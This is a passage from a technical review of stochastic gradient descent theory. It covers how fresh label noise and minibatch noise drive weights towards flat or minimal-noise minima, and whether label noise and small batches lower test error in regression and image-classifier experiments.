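Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, uses this identity to find how fast the imbalance disappears near (1, 1). For small noise and η below 1, it shrinks by an average fraction η²σ²/(1 − η) per step. The same calculation elsewhere on the curve gives

average shrinkage per step ≈ η²σ² · 2/(2 − ηTr(H)).

With η = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and a start at (2, 0.5), each step removes about 42 per cent of a displacement across the valley, so the effect of a kick fades within a few steps. The imbalance shrinks by only 0.05 per cent per step, so it takes about 1,400 steps to halve, by which time the trace has fallen from 4.25 to 2.74. Halving the learning rate would roughly quadruple the number of steps.

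### The third-order term

The same force appears in any model with enough weights. Expand the loss gradient around a minimum w\* on the surface, keeping terms up to second order in the displacement δw. The component for weight k is

(Hδw)ₖ + ½ Σᵢⱼ (∂ₖHᵢⱼ) δwᵢδwⱼ,

where ∂ₖH is the rate at which the Hessian changes as weight k changes. This second term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Averaged over a fluctuation with mean zero, the first term vanishes and the second becomes ½Tr((∂ₖH)C).

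For fresh label noise, S is σ²H/b on the surface. With small steps, the stationary covariance C is then ησ²/2b times the identity in every direction that has curvature. C is zero in the flat directions, but the Hessian's entries for those directions do not change along the surface, so leaving them out makes no difference. The average gradient along the surface is therefore

(ησ²/4b) ∂ₖTr(H).

SGD multiplies this by η and moves the other way, so the weights drift towards a smaller trace at a speed proportional to η²σ²/b. One factor of η comes from the step length and the other from the size of the fluctuation. In linear regression the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the force is zero. Blanc and colleagues note that the effect also disappears in ReLU networks with only one layer of trainable weights.

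### From local instability to a regularised loss

Blanc and colleagues proved that, when labels carry fresh noise, an interpolating solution attracts nearby weights if and only if it is a local minimum, among interpolating solutions, of the average squared length of the Jacobian rows. For a model with one output, this average is Tr(G_train), which equals the trace of the Hessian at interpolation. The proof assumes that the model's derivatives are bounded up to third order and that the label noise is bounded and has constant variance.

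They work out which solutions make this quantity small in some simple models. When the task is to recover a matrix UUᵀ from random linear measurements, the quantity is proportional on average to the sum of the matrix's singular values, so minimising it favours low rank. For a two-layer ReLU network with one input, the fitted curve at a local minimum of the quantity switches between convex and concave as few times as the data allow. In one experiment with such a network, SGD without label noise settled on a curve of length 5.2. With fresh label noise, the training error first fell close to zero, and then the curve shortened to about 4.3 over a much longer time.

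This first theorem is local. It guarantees that the weights move a distance of order η^0.4 in about η^−1.6 steps. Ignoring constants, η = 0.001 gives a distance of 0.06 after 63,000 steps, and the distance shrinks to zero as η does. Damian and colleagues add that the analysis requires η so small that this movement could not affect the model's predictions.

Their own theorem follows the weights much further. They compare SGD with gradient descent on the regularised loss

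L + λR, with λ = ησ²/b and R = −(1/2η) Tr log(I − ηH/2).

The logarithm comes from the finite-step covariance of the fluctuation, λ(2I − ηH)⁻¹, which replaces the small-step covariance used above. If the Hessian has eigenvalues hᵢ, then

R = Σ (hᵢ/4 + ηhᵢ²/16 + η²hᵢ³/48 + …),

and as η goes to zero only a quarter of the trace remains. Larger steps penalise large eigenvalues more than proportionally. An eigenvalue with ηh = 1 contributes 1.4 times the small-step value, and one with ηh = 1.8 contributes 2.6 times. As ηh approaches 2 for the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue dominates R. In the two-weight model, R reproduces the factor 2/(2 − ηTr(H)).

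The proof starts from a reference point near zero loss and shows that SGD stays close to the path of gradient descent on L + λR, apart from a small oscillation with mean zero. It then moves the reference point along the path and repeats the argument. Each repetition lowers the regularised loss by at least a fixed amount, so the process must reach an approximate stationary point. The theorem defines stationarity using L/λ + R because, without dividing by λ, every minimum of L would count as nearly stationary when λ is small, regardless of R.

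The theorem guarantees that SGD comes near a stationary point of the regularised loss at least once within a polynomial number of steps. This point need not be the flattest minimum. The guarantee requires that the model can reach zero training loss and that its outputs have well-behaved derivatives. The learning rate must stay below 2/h_max by a fixed margin, where h_max bounds the curvature, and the loss must not become too flat just outside its minima. Training must also start close to zero loss, and λ must be small.

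Damian and colleagues extend the result to momentum, which multiplies λ by 1/(1 − μ), and to binary classification with randomly flipped labels. Ordinary cross-entropy has no minimum at finite outputs, but if a fifth of the labels are flipped at random at each step, the average logistic loss is lowest at an output of ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of the correct class. The flips therefore create a surface of minima to which the theory can apply.

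One experiment tested the prediction on ResNet18, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10. Training started from two networks that classified every training image correctly but did poorly on test images. With a fifth of the labels flipped anew at each step, SGD moved away from both starting points, the trace of the Hessian fell, and test accuracy rose. The effect was stronger at higher learning rates. But flipping labels also changes the average loss, so some of the early movement may have been towards the new minima of that loss rather than along the old ones.

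### Movement over 1/η² steps

A drift of order η² per step needs about 1/η² steps to cover a fixed distance. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the movement on this timescale. The number of steps needed to jump a barrier between separate valleys is generally exponential in 1/η, so at small learning rates the weights drift within one connected surface far faster than they jump between valleys.

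They separate the slow movement from the fast fluctuation by tracking the minimum that gradient descent with infinitely small steps would reach from the current weights. The pull back to the surface does not change this point, so only the slow movement is left. They prove that, as η goes to zero, the position after T/η² steps converges in distribution to a random process on the surface.

The result holds for any noise covariance. Noise along the surface makes the weights wander randomly on it, while noise perpendicular to the surface makes them drift, through the third derivatives of the loss. Fresh label noise pushes the weights along rows of the Jacobian, which are perpendicular to the surface, so the weights no longer wander randomly. The limit is then a deterministic flow down the gradient of Tr(H)/4, multiplied by the noise variance.

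This theorem requires a smooth surface on which the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction off the surface. It also assumes that gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches the surface from anywhere nearby, and that the limiting process never leaves this neighbourhood. The theorem describes the whole path, but only for vanishing steps. Damian and colleagues allow larger steps but guarantee only a visit to a stationary point. The path can also end at a local minimum of the trace that is not the global minimum. Li and colleagues prove that the flow reaches the flattest solution from almost every starting point in a regression whose coefficients have the form u² − v², provided the true rule is sparse and there is enough data.

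### Why ordinary minibatch noise need not do the same

Without fresh label noise, S is zero at interpolation. Every term in Li and colleagues' equation is then zero, so the weights stay at the first minimum they reach. Damian and colleagues also note that ordinary SGD cannot leave a bad interpolating solution. With cross-entropy, a little noise remains, so this is only approximately true.

The residuals cause some movement before training converges, but it is small when η is small. Suppose gradient descent without label noise starts the two-weight model at (3, 1), where the imbalance is 8. With η = 0.01, Hofmann's small-step formula predicts that the imbalance will shrink by a total of about 0.2 per cent before the weights come to rest. With fresh label noise, it would keep shrinking.

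A large learning rate can keep weights from settling in sharp minima, even without noise. With η = 0.5, minima of the two-weight model are unstable if their trace is above 4. Weights that start just beside (2, 0.5), where the trace is 4.25, swing across the valley in growing steps. The swings shrink the imbalance until the weights can settle, which Hofmann's formula predicts will happen at a trace of about 3.75. This effect stops once the minimum is stable, whereas drift from fresh label noise continues even when the trace is below 4.

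If a model cannot fit all its labels, ordinary minibatch noise persists. The minima may still form a connected surface, for example because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. The force ½Tr((∂ₖH)C) then acts along the surface, but S need not be proportional to the Hessian. Damian and colleagues show that this force is not generally the gradient of a fixed function, and give an example in which minibatch SGD circulates forever.

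In their work on noise balance, Ziyin and colleagues find that movement along the direction of the rescaling symmetry stops when the gradient noise in the two groups of weights has equal total variance. For a product of two single weights, u and v, this happens when u² equals v², which is also where the minimum is flattest. In their simulation of a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 200 hidden units, the noise in the two layers became equal, but the layers' norms became only approximately equal. Balanced noise is therefore a different condition from balanced weights when a model has several outputs.

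### Minimal noise instead of minimal sharpness

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, turn this difference into a counterexample to the idea that SGD generally favours flat minima. They take from earlier work the claim that SGD with a small learning rate effectively minimises

L + (η/4) · average squared length of the batch gradient.

At a minimum of L the full gradient is zero, so the penalty equals (η/4)Tr(S). Stationary fluctuation raises the average training loss by the same amount. As η goes to zero, the minimisers of the whole expression approach the minima of L where Tr(S) is smallest. The paper calls this minimal fluctuation, meaning fluctuation of the gradients, not of the weights.

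When a model has several outputs, the Jacobian Jᵢ of each example has one row per output. Let Σ_ε be the covariance of the label errors across the outputs, with errors independent of the inputs. Near a minimum where the residuals consist only of these errors,

Tr(S) = (1/b) · average of Tr(Σ_ε JᵢJᵢᵀ), whereas Tr(H) = average of Tr(JᵢJᵢᵀ).

If the label errors are uncorrelated and equally large in all outputs, Tr(S) and Tr(H) are proportional, and the minimum with the least noise is also the flattest. Otherwise, Tr(S) scales each output's sensitivity by the noise in its labels, while Tr(H) counts all outputs equally. An output with nearly perfect labels can then become very sensitive to the weights while adding little to Tr(S).

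A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs shows how this happens. The inputs are independent with variance 1, and each label equals the matching input plus an error. Suppose hidden unit k receives only input k, with weight uₖ, and feeds only output k, with weight vₖ. Any weights with u₁v₁ = u₂v₂ = 1 give the right function. The flattest of these minima has all four weights equal to 1, and its Hessian has a trace of 8.

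Now let the label errors have standard deviation 1 in the first output and 0.1 in the second. Hidden unit 2 also has a weight leading to the noisy first output. This weight is zero, but the noise in its gradient grows with u₂². For b = 1, the gradients of the unit's outgoing weights have a total variance of 1.01u₂², and those of its incoming weights 0.02v₂². The sum is smallest when v₂² is about 7.1 and u₂² about 0.14. For hidden unit 1, the corresponding sum is smallest when v₁² is about 0.71 and u₁² about 1.41. Together, these values reduce Tr(S) from 4.04 at the flattest solution to 3.13, but raise the trace of the Hessian from 8 to 18.7. If the second output's errors had a standard deviation of 0.01, the trace of the Hessian where Tr(S) is smallest would be 146.

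For two layers, the SGD update itself confirms this end point. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices, x the input and e the vector of residuals. With b = 1, one step changes W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ by exactly

η² ( ‖e‖² W₁xxᵀW₁ᵀ − ‖x‖² W₂ᵀeeᵀW₂ ).

This is the matrix version of the rule for Δ. When the residuals are just label errors, the average change is zero if

Tr(Σ_ε) W₁Σ_xW₁ᵀ = Tr(Σ_x) W₂ᵀΣ_εW₂,

where Σ_x is the covariance of the inputs. This is also the condition for Tr(S) to be as small as possible among networks that compute the same function.

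The main theorem of Xu and colleagues covers a linear network of any depth D whose labels follow a linear rule V plus noise. Let P be the symmetric square root of Σ_ε^½ V Σ_x Vᵀ Σ_ε^½, let p be its trace, and let m be the number of outputs. If the network is wide enough, every solution with minimal noise has the same trace:

Tr(H) = (D − 1) p^((D−2)/D) [Tr(Σ_ε)Tr(Σ_x)]^(1/D) Tr(Σ_ε⁻¹P) + m p^(2(D−1)/D) Tr(Σ_x)^(1/D) / Tr(Σ_ε)^((D−1)/D).

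The smallest trace of any solution is

D p₀^(2(D−1)/D) [m Tr(Σ_x)]^(1/D),

where p₀ is the sum of the singular values of VΣ_x^½. The two traces agree when Σ_ε is a multiple of the identity, whatever the multiple. The overall strength of the noise therefore affects how fast the weights move but not where they end up.

When the noise is unequal, the sharpness of the selected minimum depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ε. If V and the covariances have full rank, the Hessian's trace at that minimum is at least a constant times D√κ and at most another constant times Dκ. The trace can therefore become arbitrarily large as κ grows, even though much flatter solutions fit equally well. The same bounds hold for the Hessian's largest eigenvalue when the matrices share their principal directions.

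The end point also does not depend on the starting weights. Training that starts in a flat region moves to a sharper one, and training that starts in a sharp region moves to a flatter one, until both reach the same trace. A rise or fall in sharpness during a single run therefore does not show which minima SGD favours.

### Tests on linear and nonlinear networks

Xu and colleagues first trained a three-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs, using η = 0.01 and b = 10. With label errors of standard deviation 10 in both outputs, the network reached the minimal trace, which is 12 according to the formula. With standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, it became much sharper, as expected from the formula, which gives a trace of about 258. Runs with different initial scales converged to the same sharpness.

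Switching from SGD to gradient descent on a single batch of 1,000 examples partway through training stopped the sharpening, which is strong evidence that the noise was causing it. Gradient descent can also sharpen a network as it learns, but that sharpening would not have depended on minibatches.

The nonlinear tests used small models. In most of them, a network with 4 hidden units learned from the outputs of a randomly initialised network with 100, plus label noise. The models included:

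| Model | Task | Unequal noise (standard deviations) | Equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU network | Imitate a larger network, 2 outputs | 3 and 0.03 | 3 |
| Two-layer ReLU network, 128 hidden units | Classify MNIST digits | 10 for five classes, 1 for the other five | 10 |
| Transformer with two attention heads | Imitate a larger transformer | 4 for one output dimension, 0.04 for the rest | 4 |

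Unequal noise gave a larger Hessian trace than equal noise in all three. In a further comparison that also included recurrent networks (RNNs), the ratio of the two traces rose as the noise became more unequal, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. The ratio levelled off at extreme inequality. Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the very long training that the sharpest solutions would need.

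These comparisons are less conclusive than the linear ones. The unequal condition kept the largest noise level and reduced the others, so it also had less noise in total. That alone could leave a nonlinear network sharper by slowing its drift towards flat minima. The MNIST test also added Gaussian noise to the labels and then passed them through a softmax. This changes the average label as well as its variance, so the two conditions do not share the same minima. Switching to gradient descent would help settle this, but that test is reported only for the linear network.

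Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise may explain why transformers sharpen when trained on text, since common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. They did not test this explanation on a language model. Their theory also covers only small learning rates and the end point of training, so larger learning rates might suppress the sharpening.

### Reconciling the theorems

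The earlier theorems about fresh label noise concern models with one output, so Σ_ε is a single number and the noise cannot differ between outputs. Then Tr(S) = σ²Tr(H)/b, and the penalty (η/4)Tr(S) becomes λTr(H)/4, which is exactly the small-step limit of λR. Xu and colleagues thus agree with Damian and colleagues where their assumptions overlap. The general theorem of Li and colleagues also allows several outputs with unequal noise. Only its corollary about flatness needs S to be proportional to the Hessian, and unequal label noise breaks that condition.

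The rule that weights drift towards minimal noise also has exceptions. The expression that Xu and colleagues minimise is a fixed function of the weights, so it cannot describe the endless circulation that Damian and colleagues construct. It also fails for artificial noise that is equally strong in all directions and at all weights, because Tr(S) is then the same everywhere, which would imply no drift. Li and colleagues prove that such noise makes the weights wander randomly along the surface and also drift towards a smaller sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues. In the two-weight valley, this drift points towards the flatter part, as it does with fresh label noise, but the random wandering keeps carrying the weights away.

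## Does adding label noise during training lower test error?

Fresh label noise usually moves the weights towards flatter minima, but flatter minima do not necessarily have lower test error. Test error falls only if the move reduces bias by enough to outweigh the error from the fluctuations that the noise adds. Theorists have proved that it falls in a few simple models. Experiments on image classifiers also show gains, mostly over baselines that lack the usual regularisation.

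The noise has to be resampled during training, because a large network can memorise fixed label errors. The proofs below also assume that the original labels are correct, so they do not imply that annotation errors help.

### Recovering a sparse target

The strongest theoretical results concern sparse targets, in which only a few of many coefficients differ from zero. Li and colleagues study a regression with d coefficients of the form wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². The model is linear in its inputs but not in its weights u and v, so some solutions are sharper than others. If every input coordinate is +1 or −1, the trace of the Hessian at a zero-loss solution is

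Tr(H) = 4 Σ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

For a given wⱼ, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. The flattest solution therefore has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, a criterion statisticians have long used to find sparse solutions.

Suppose there are four coefficients and three training examples, with inputs (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). All three labels are 1. The coefficients (1 + t, t, t, t) fit these labels for every number t. The sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, which gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Training with fresh label noise leads to this solution. If u and v start out equal and very large, the Jacobian hardly changes during training (the kernel or lazy regime), and gradient descent without noise finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

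On whitened inputs, if the true coefficients are (1, 0, 0, 0), label noise gives zero test error and gradient descent gives 0.25. If the true coefficients are instead (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), the training labels are the same but the two test errors are swapped. Label noise therefore helps here only if the target is sparse, which cannot be determined from these training data.

For a target with κ nonzero coefficients out of d, Li and colleagues prove that SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples. Gradient descent in the kernel regime needs on the order of d, because its expected squared error with n examples is at least (1 − n/d)‖w\*‖², where w\* holds the true coefficients. With κ = 5 and d = 10,000, κ ln d is about 46. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, but if it were 10, SGD with label noise would succeed with about 460 examples. With that many, gradient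 descent in the kernel regime would still have at least 95 per cent of the error of always predicting zero. The guarantee for label noise again requires a small learning rate, and the lower bound applies to a model with an exactly fixed Jacobian.

### Why Gaussian noise does not do the same

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved an earlier result for coefficients of the form vⱼ², with Gaussian inputs and true coefficients of 0 or 1. If r coefficients are nonzero, the proof requires about r² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a learning rate that falls in three stages. At the first rate, the noise shrinks every weight below 1/d. At the second, the weights for the nonzero coefficients grow while the others keep shrinking. At the third, the weights converge.

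The weights shrink because the gradient for vⱼ in this model contains a factor of vⱼ, so label noise moves large weights more than small ones. HaoChen and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk in which a weight v starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability. One step up and one step down multiply v by 1 − η², which is less than 1. With η = 0.1, the median after 1,000 steps is about 0.007, although a few very large values keep the mean at 1. Gaussian noise of constant size spreads the weight out without shrinking it, giving a standard deviation of about 3.2 after the same number of steps.

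They also prove a negative result for gradient descent with spherical Gaussian noise, which is equally strong in all directions and at all weights. We would normally describe its long-run behaviour by a stationary distribution that favours low loss. When n is at most d/3, no such distribution exists, even if all the true coefficients are zero. In that case the zero solution is the flattest, but the slightly sharper zero-loss solutions extend to infinity and take up infinitely more volume. The argument assumes no weight penalty. If a multiple of the squared length of the weights were added to the loss, a stationary distribution would exist, but this would not by itself guarantee a low test error.

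In the simulation, the model has 100 weights, 5 nonzero true coefficients and 40 examples. Label noise of ±1 led to a lower test error than Gaussian noise of any strength tried, even though the Gaussian runs were four times as long. The comparison was not quite even, because only the label-noise runs reduced the learning rate over time, but simulated minibatch noise at a constant learning rate also beat Gaussian noise. The theorem needs noise of order τ²d², where τ is the initial size of the weights. That would be about 10,000 here, so label noise worked in the simulation with far less noise than the proof requires.

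Other methods do equally well on this problem. HaoChen and colleagues note that the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, recovers the target from an optimal number of examples. They also cite proofs that gradient descent without noise succeeds if the initial weights are small enough. Weight decay, which adds a small penalty on the squared length of the weights, should work too. For inputs of ±1, the trace that label noise reduces is exactly four times that squared length, so both methods favour the same zero-loss solution. The gap between κ ln d and d is therefore between label noise and gradient descent with large initial weights and no weight decay.

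### Weak signals in noisy inputs

Label noise can also help when the inputs contain a lot of irrelevant variation. Huang and colleagues describe a weak-signal setting where ordinary gradient descent fails but gradient descent with fresh label flips succeeds. Each input has one patch holding the signal ±μ, whose sign is the label, and one patch of Gaussian noise with variance σ_p² in each of d dimensions.

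Early in training, the network learns the signal and memorises the noise patches at the same time, and both grow exponentially. The signal grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖². A noise patch has a squared length of about σ_p²d but occurs in only one of the n examples, so its rate is proportional to σ_p²d/n. Up to constants, memorisation is faster when

‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) < 1/n.

The square root of the left-hand side is the signal-to-noise ratio. Below this threshold, ordinary gradient descent fits the training labels using the noise patches before it has learned much of the signal. The loss is then close to zero, so little gradient remains for learning the rest of the signal.

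Redrawing the label flips at each training step keeps the gradient from vanishing. Suppose the output favours an example's correct label by 2.2. Under logistic loss, the correct label pushes the output up with a strength of 0.1, and a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. If a tenth of the draws are flipped, the pushes balance on average, so memorisation of that example stalls. All the examples contribute to the signal direction, so the random flips largely average out there. Huang and colleagues prove that the signal keeps growing until it dominates the predictions, with a test error of at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. Learning the signal takes longer than memorising the noise by a factor of roughly σ_p²d/(n‖μ‖²).

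They tested this on 200 synthetic examples with d = 2,000, a signal of length 2 and σ_p² = 0.25. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.09, close to the threshold of 1/√200, or 0.07. After 2,000 steps, gradient descent without label noise had reduced the training loss almost to zero, and memorisation far exceeded signal learning. With 10 per cent of labels flipped during training, the training loss stayed around 0.5, memorisation levelled off and test accuracy kept rising. The theorem requires d to be at least of order n², here 40,000, so the benefit also appears well outside the conditions of the proof. In another comparison, with 100 to 700 examples and signal-to-noise ratios from 0.03 to 0.10, training with label noise reached perfect test accuracy in a wider range of settings than training without it.

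The kind of label noise mattered little. Flip rates of 30 and 40 per cent also beat gradient descent, as did multiplying each label by a random number. Two multipliers were Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and 0.6, which reverse the label's sign in 16 and 27 per cent of draws. The other two were uniform on [−1, 2] and [−2, 3], which reverse it in 33 and 40 per cent.

The results also held for a three-layer network and for small image datasets with added noise. One dataset had 100 handwritten zeros and ones with noise around the borders, and another had 100 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Every experiment compared label noise only with plain gradient descent. A comparison with label smoothing, which has the same balance point of 2.2 but no randomness, would separate the effect of the random flips from the effect of softer labels.

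### From lazy to rich training

In both settings label noise prevents a failure of gradient descent, which either stays in the lazy regime or memorises too early. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that compared minibatch noise with curvature, examine the escape from the lazy regime in a two-layer linear network. Hidden unit i has a vector of incoming weights wᵢ and one outgoing weight aᵢ. If x is the input and r the residual, including the label noise, one SGD step changes the difference between their squared lengths by

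−η²r² [ (wᵢ·x)² − aᵢ²‖x‖² ].

This is the rule that balances the two weights in the model f = uv, extended to vectors. The outgoing weights start out small, so the first term dominates and the incoming weights shrink. The first term is also the square of the step that aᵢ takes, so the incoming weights shrink because label noise makes the outgoing ones oscillate. The team prove that every hidden unit leaves the lazy regime after on the order of 1/(σ²η²√m) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of hidden units. The units then turn towards the direction of the true rule. This is called rich training or feature learning.

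These theorems explain the weights better than they explain test error. The analysis of the second phase switches the noise off and assumes at least 1/η² examples, enough to make the inputs' covariance nearly the identity matrix. With that much data, only one linear function fits the labels, and gradient descent in the lazy regime would find it too. Label noise could lower test error only with fewer examples or a nonlinear network.

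The experiments support the mechanism. In the linear network, Zhang and colleagues switched the label noise on and off every 5,000 steps, and the incoming weights shrank only while it was on. They also trained WideResNet image classifiers on 64 images from CIFAR-10. Without label noise, the loss curves closely followed those of a linearised network. When label noise was added, the curves departed from the linearised ones and the first layer's weights shrank.

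Methods other than label noise can also move a network out of the lazy regime. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss, produced the same two phases in the linear network. The paper also cites evidence that small initial weights, weight decay and large learning rates lead to rich training.

### What the generalisation bounds leave out

A general theorem might show, without assuming a particular target, that label noise helps. *Generalization Bounds for Label Noise Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Huh and Rebeschini, 2024) bounds the generalisation gap, the expected test loss minus the training loss, by bounding how much the trained model's loss can change when one training example is replaced. With n training examples and a learning rate proportional to n^(−2/3), the gap is at most of order n^(−2/3). The best earlier bound for SGD with Gaussian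 noise, under similar assumptions, is of order n^(−1/2).

For 50,000 examples these rates are about 1/1,360 and 1/220, but the constants matter far more than this difference. The bound for label noise grows with the number of weights to the power 5/2, which is a factor of 10¹⁵ for a million weights. A smaller upper bound also doesn't mean that an algorithm has a smaller gap, and neither bound applies to SGD without added noise.

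The assumptions are a bigger problem. One of them, uniform dissipativity, requires two copies of the training process that receive the same noise to approach each other at a rate α, wherever they start. The loss must then have a curvature of at least α/2 in every direction, so it can have only one minimum. The theory therefore excludes the drift between minima through which label noise could lower the bias. Huh and Rebeschini also assume that the gradient changes by less than α/2 per unit of movement, so the curvature must be below α/2. No loss can satisfy both conditions as printed.

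Test loss is the training loss plus the gap, so even a valid bound on the gap would cover only part of it. A model that ignores its inputs can have almost no gap and still be useless. Label noise often raises the training loss, as it did in the weak-signal experiments.

Damian and colleagues informally derive a different bound for deep networks, dropping higher-order terms. The bound increases with the square root of their sharpness penalty R and with the size of the weights, and decreases with the output margin, the amount by which the correct class wins. It gives a reason to expect flatter minima to generalise better if the size of the weights and the margins stay the same. But label flips also limit the margins, because they make the average loss lowest at a finite output. A smaller R therefore does not guarantee a smaller bound.

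### Image classifiers and their baselines

The table lists the main experiments on image classifiers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Study | Network and data | Batch size | Labels flipped per step | Test accuracy with label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaoChen and colleagues | VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 256 | 10 per cent, later less | 13 to 15 points above the same batch size without noise; level with a batch size of 26 |
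| Damian and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-10, starting from 76 per cent accuracy | 256 | 20 per cent | Level with ordinary SGD |
| Damian and colleagues | The same, starting from 48 per cent | 256 | 20 per cent | Within 1 per cent of ordinary SGD |
| Huang and colleagues | VGG-16, 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 20 per cent | Above gradient descent at every level of image noise |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Minibatches | 5, 10 or 20 per cent | Around 1.5 per cent above ordinary SGD |

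In a 2020 experiment by HaoChen and colleagues, adding label noise to batches of 256 raised accuracy to about the level reached with batches of 26 and no label noise, whereas tuned Gaussian noise raised it by only about 2 points. All runs had the same number of steps, so the large-batch runs went through the training set about 2,100 times and the small-batch runs about 210 times. The label noise combined random flips with a zero-mean perturbation of the gradient with respect to the outputs, so the result does not show what flips alone would do.

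Damian and colleagues (2021) tested whether label noise could improve a network that had already reached a poor solution. They started from two such networks. One had converged at 76 per cent accuracy under full-batch gradient descent, and the other had memorised random labels before learning the correct ones. Further training with freshly flipped labels raised both to about the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start. This is good evidence that label noise can move a network to a better minimum, but it doesn't show that adding label noise to ordinary SGD would lower test error.

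In a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues, label noise lowered test error compared with ordinary training, but the setting was chosen to be hard. They used 100 images per class, added noise to the high-frequency components of each image and trained for 5,000 epochs. Each step used the full training set, so there was no minibatch noise. The advantage of label noise grew with the amount of image noise, in line with their theory.

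Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to normal practice by comparing label noise with minibatch SGD on an ordinary image classifier. Label noise improved accuracy at all three flip rates. The networks trained with it also kept more of their accuracy after pruning, which suggests sparser solutions. But the accuracy gain was about a tenth of what HaoChen and colleagues found over large batches, and both runs lacked momentum and weight decay.

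The missing weight decay matters most. HaoChen, Damian and their colleagues also switched it off to isolate the effect of the noise. In the sparse regression, weight decay and label noise favour the same solution, and in the linear network label noise works by shrinking weights, which weight decay does directly. A tuned weight penalty might therefore have given some of the 1.5 per cent gain without label noise. Changing only the weight decay in the ResNet-18 experiment, with and without label flips, would show how much of the gain remains.

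## Does training with small batches lower test error?

Small batches often lower test error when training passes over the same examples many times, most clearly in comparison with very large batches. Full-batch training can match small batches if it has enough steps and explicit regularisation. When training uses each example about once, as is common for language models, small batches can still make better use of a fixed amount of data, but experiments in this setting have found no sign that the noise itself leads to better solutions.

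### What else changes with the batch size

No experiment can change the batch size b and nothing else. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs take about 156,000 steps with b = 64 but only 610 with b = 16,384. If both runs take the same number of steps, the run with the larger batch makes 256 times as many passes over the data. The best learning rate also grows roughly in proportion to b while b is small, then stops growing because larger steps would be unstable.

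*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) distinguishes three training budgets: equal epochs, equal steps and unlimited training. With equal epochs, large batches take fewer steps and may not reach a low training loss, so any gap in test error could be due to poor optimisation. With equal steps, small batches process less data. A lower test error with small batches is good evidence that they generalise better only if their training loss is no lower.

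### Large batches and sharp minima

The modern debate began with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016). They compared batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training set. They used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, and trained until the loss stopped improving, with no limit on epochs or steps.

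To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest training loss in a small box around the final weights, where each weight w could move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). Sharpness is the rise from the original loss to that maximum, as a percentage of one plus the original loss. TIMIT in the table is a speech dataset.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
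|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0 | 59.5 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 | 46.5 | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 | 57.8 | 13 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98 per cent throughout, so underfitting cannot explain most of the gap. Test accuracy did not peak and then decline either, so early stopping would not have helped. Keskar and colleagues concluded that minibatch noise drives the weights out of sharp minima and into flat ones, which generalise better (the flat-minima hypothesis).

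The paper's evidence that sharper minima lead to higher test error is only a loose correlation. On MNIST, the large-batch minimum was about 170 times as sharp as the small-batch one, but accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. For the shallow network on CIFAR-100, the minimum was 9 times as sharp and accuracy was 3.1 points lower. Data augmentation and adversarial training also narrowed the accuracy gap, while the large-batch minima stayed relatively sharp.

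The training recipe accounted for part of the gap. In *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry trained with large batches for more epochs, using a learning rate proportional to the square root of b. Batch normalisation standardises a network's internal signals using averages over a batch, and they instead took these averages over small groups of examples, whatever the batch size. With these changes, moderately large batches generalised as well as small ones.

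### The noise scale as a predictor

Keskar and colleagues varied only the batch size, but the noise scale η/b also depends on the learning rate. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues varied both in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017). They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They trained each network for 300 epochs and kept only those with about 100 per cent training accuracy. Networks trained with a higher η/b had a smaller Hessian and higher validation accuracy, and those with the same ratio had similar accuracy whatever their batch size.

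Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the effect of η/b under fixed label noise by replacing 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST training labels with random ones and training networks for 1,000 epochs. Among networks that had memorised at least 99.9 per cent of the random labels, those trained with a higher η/b were more accurate on validation images.

Noise may not be the only cause of these correlations. With n examples, the number of steps is n/b times the number of epochs, so

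learning rate × number of steps = n × epochs × η/b.

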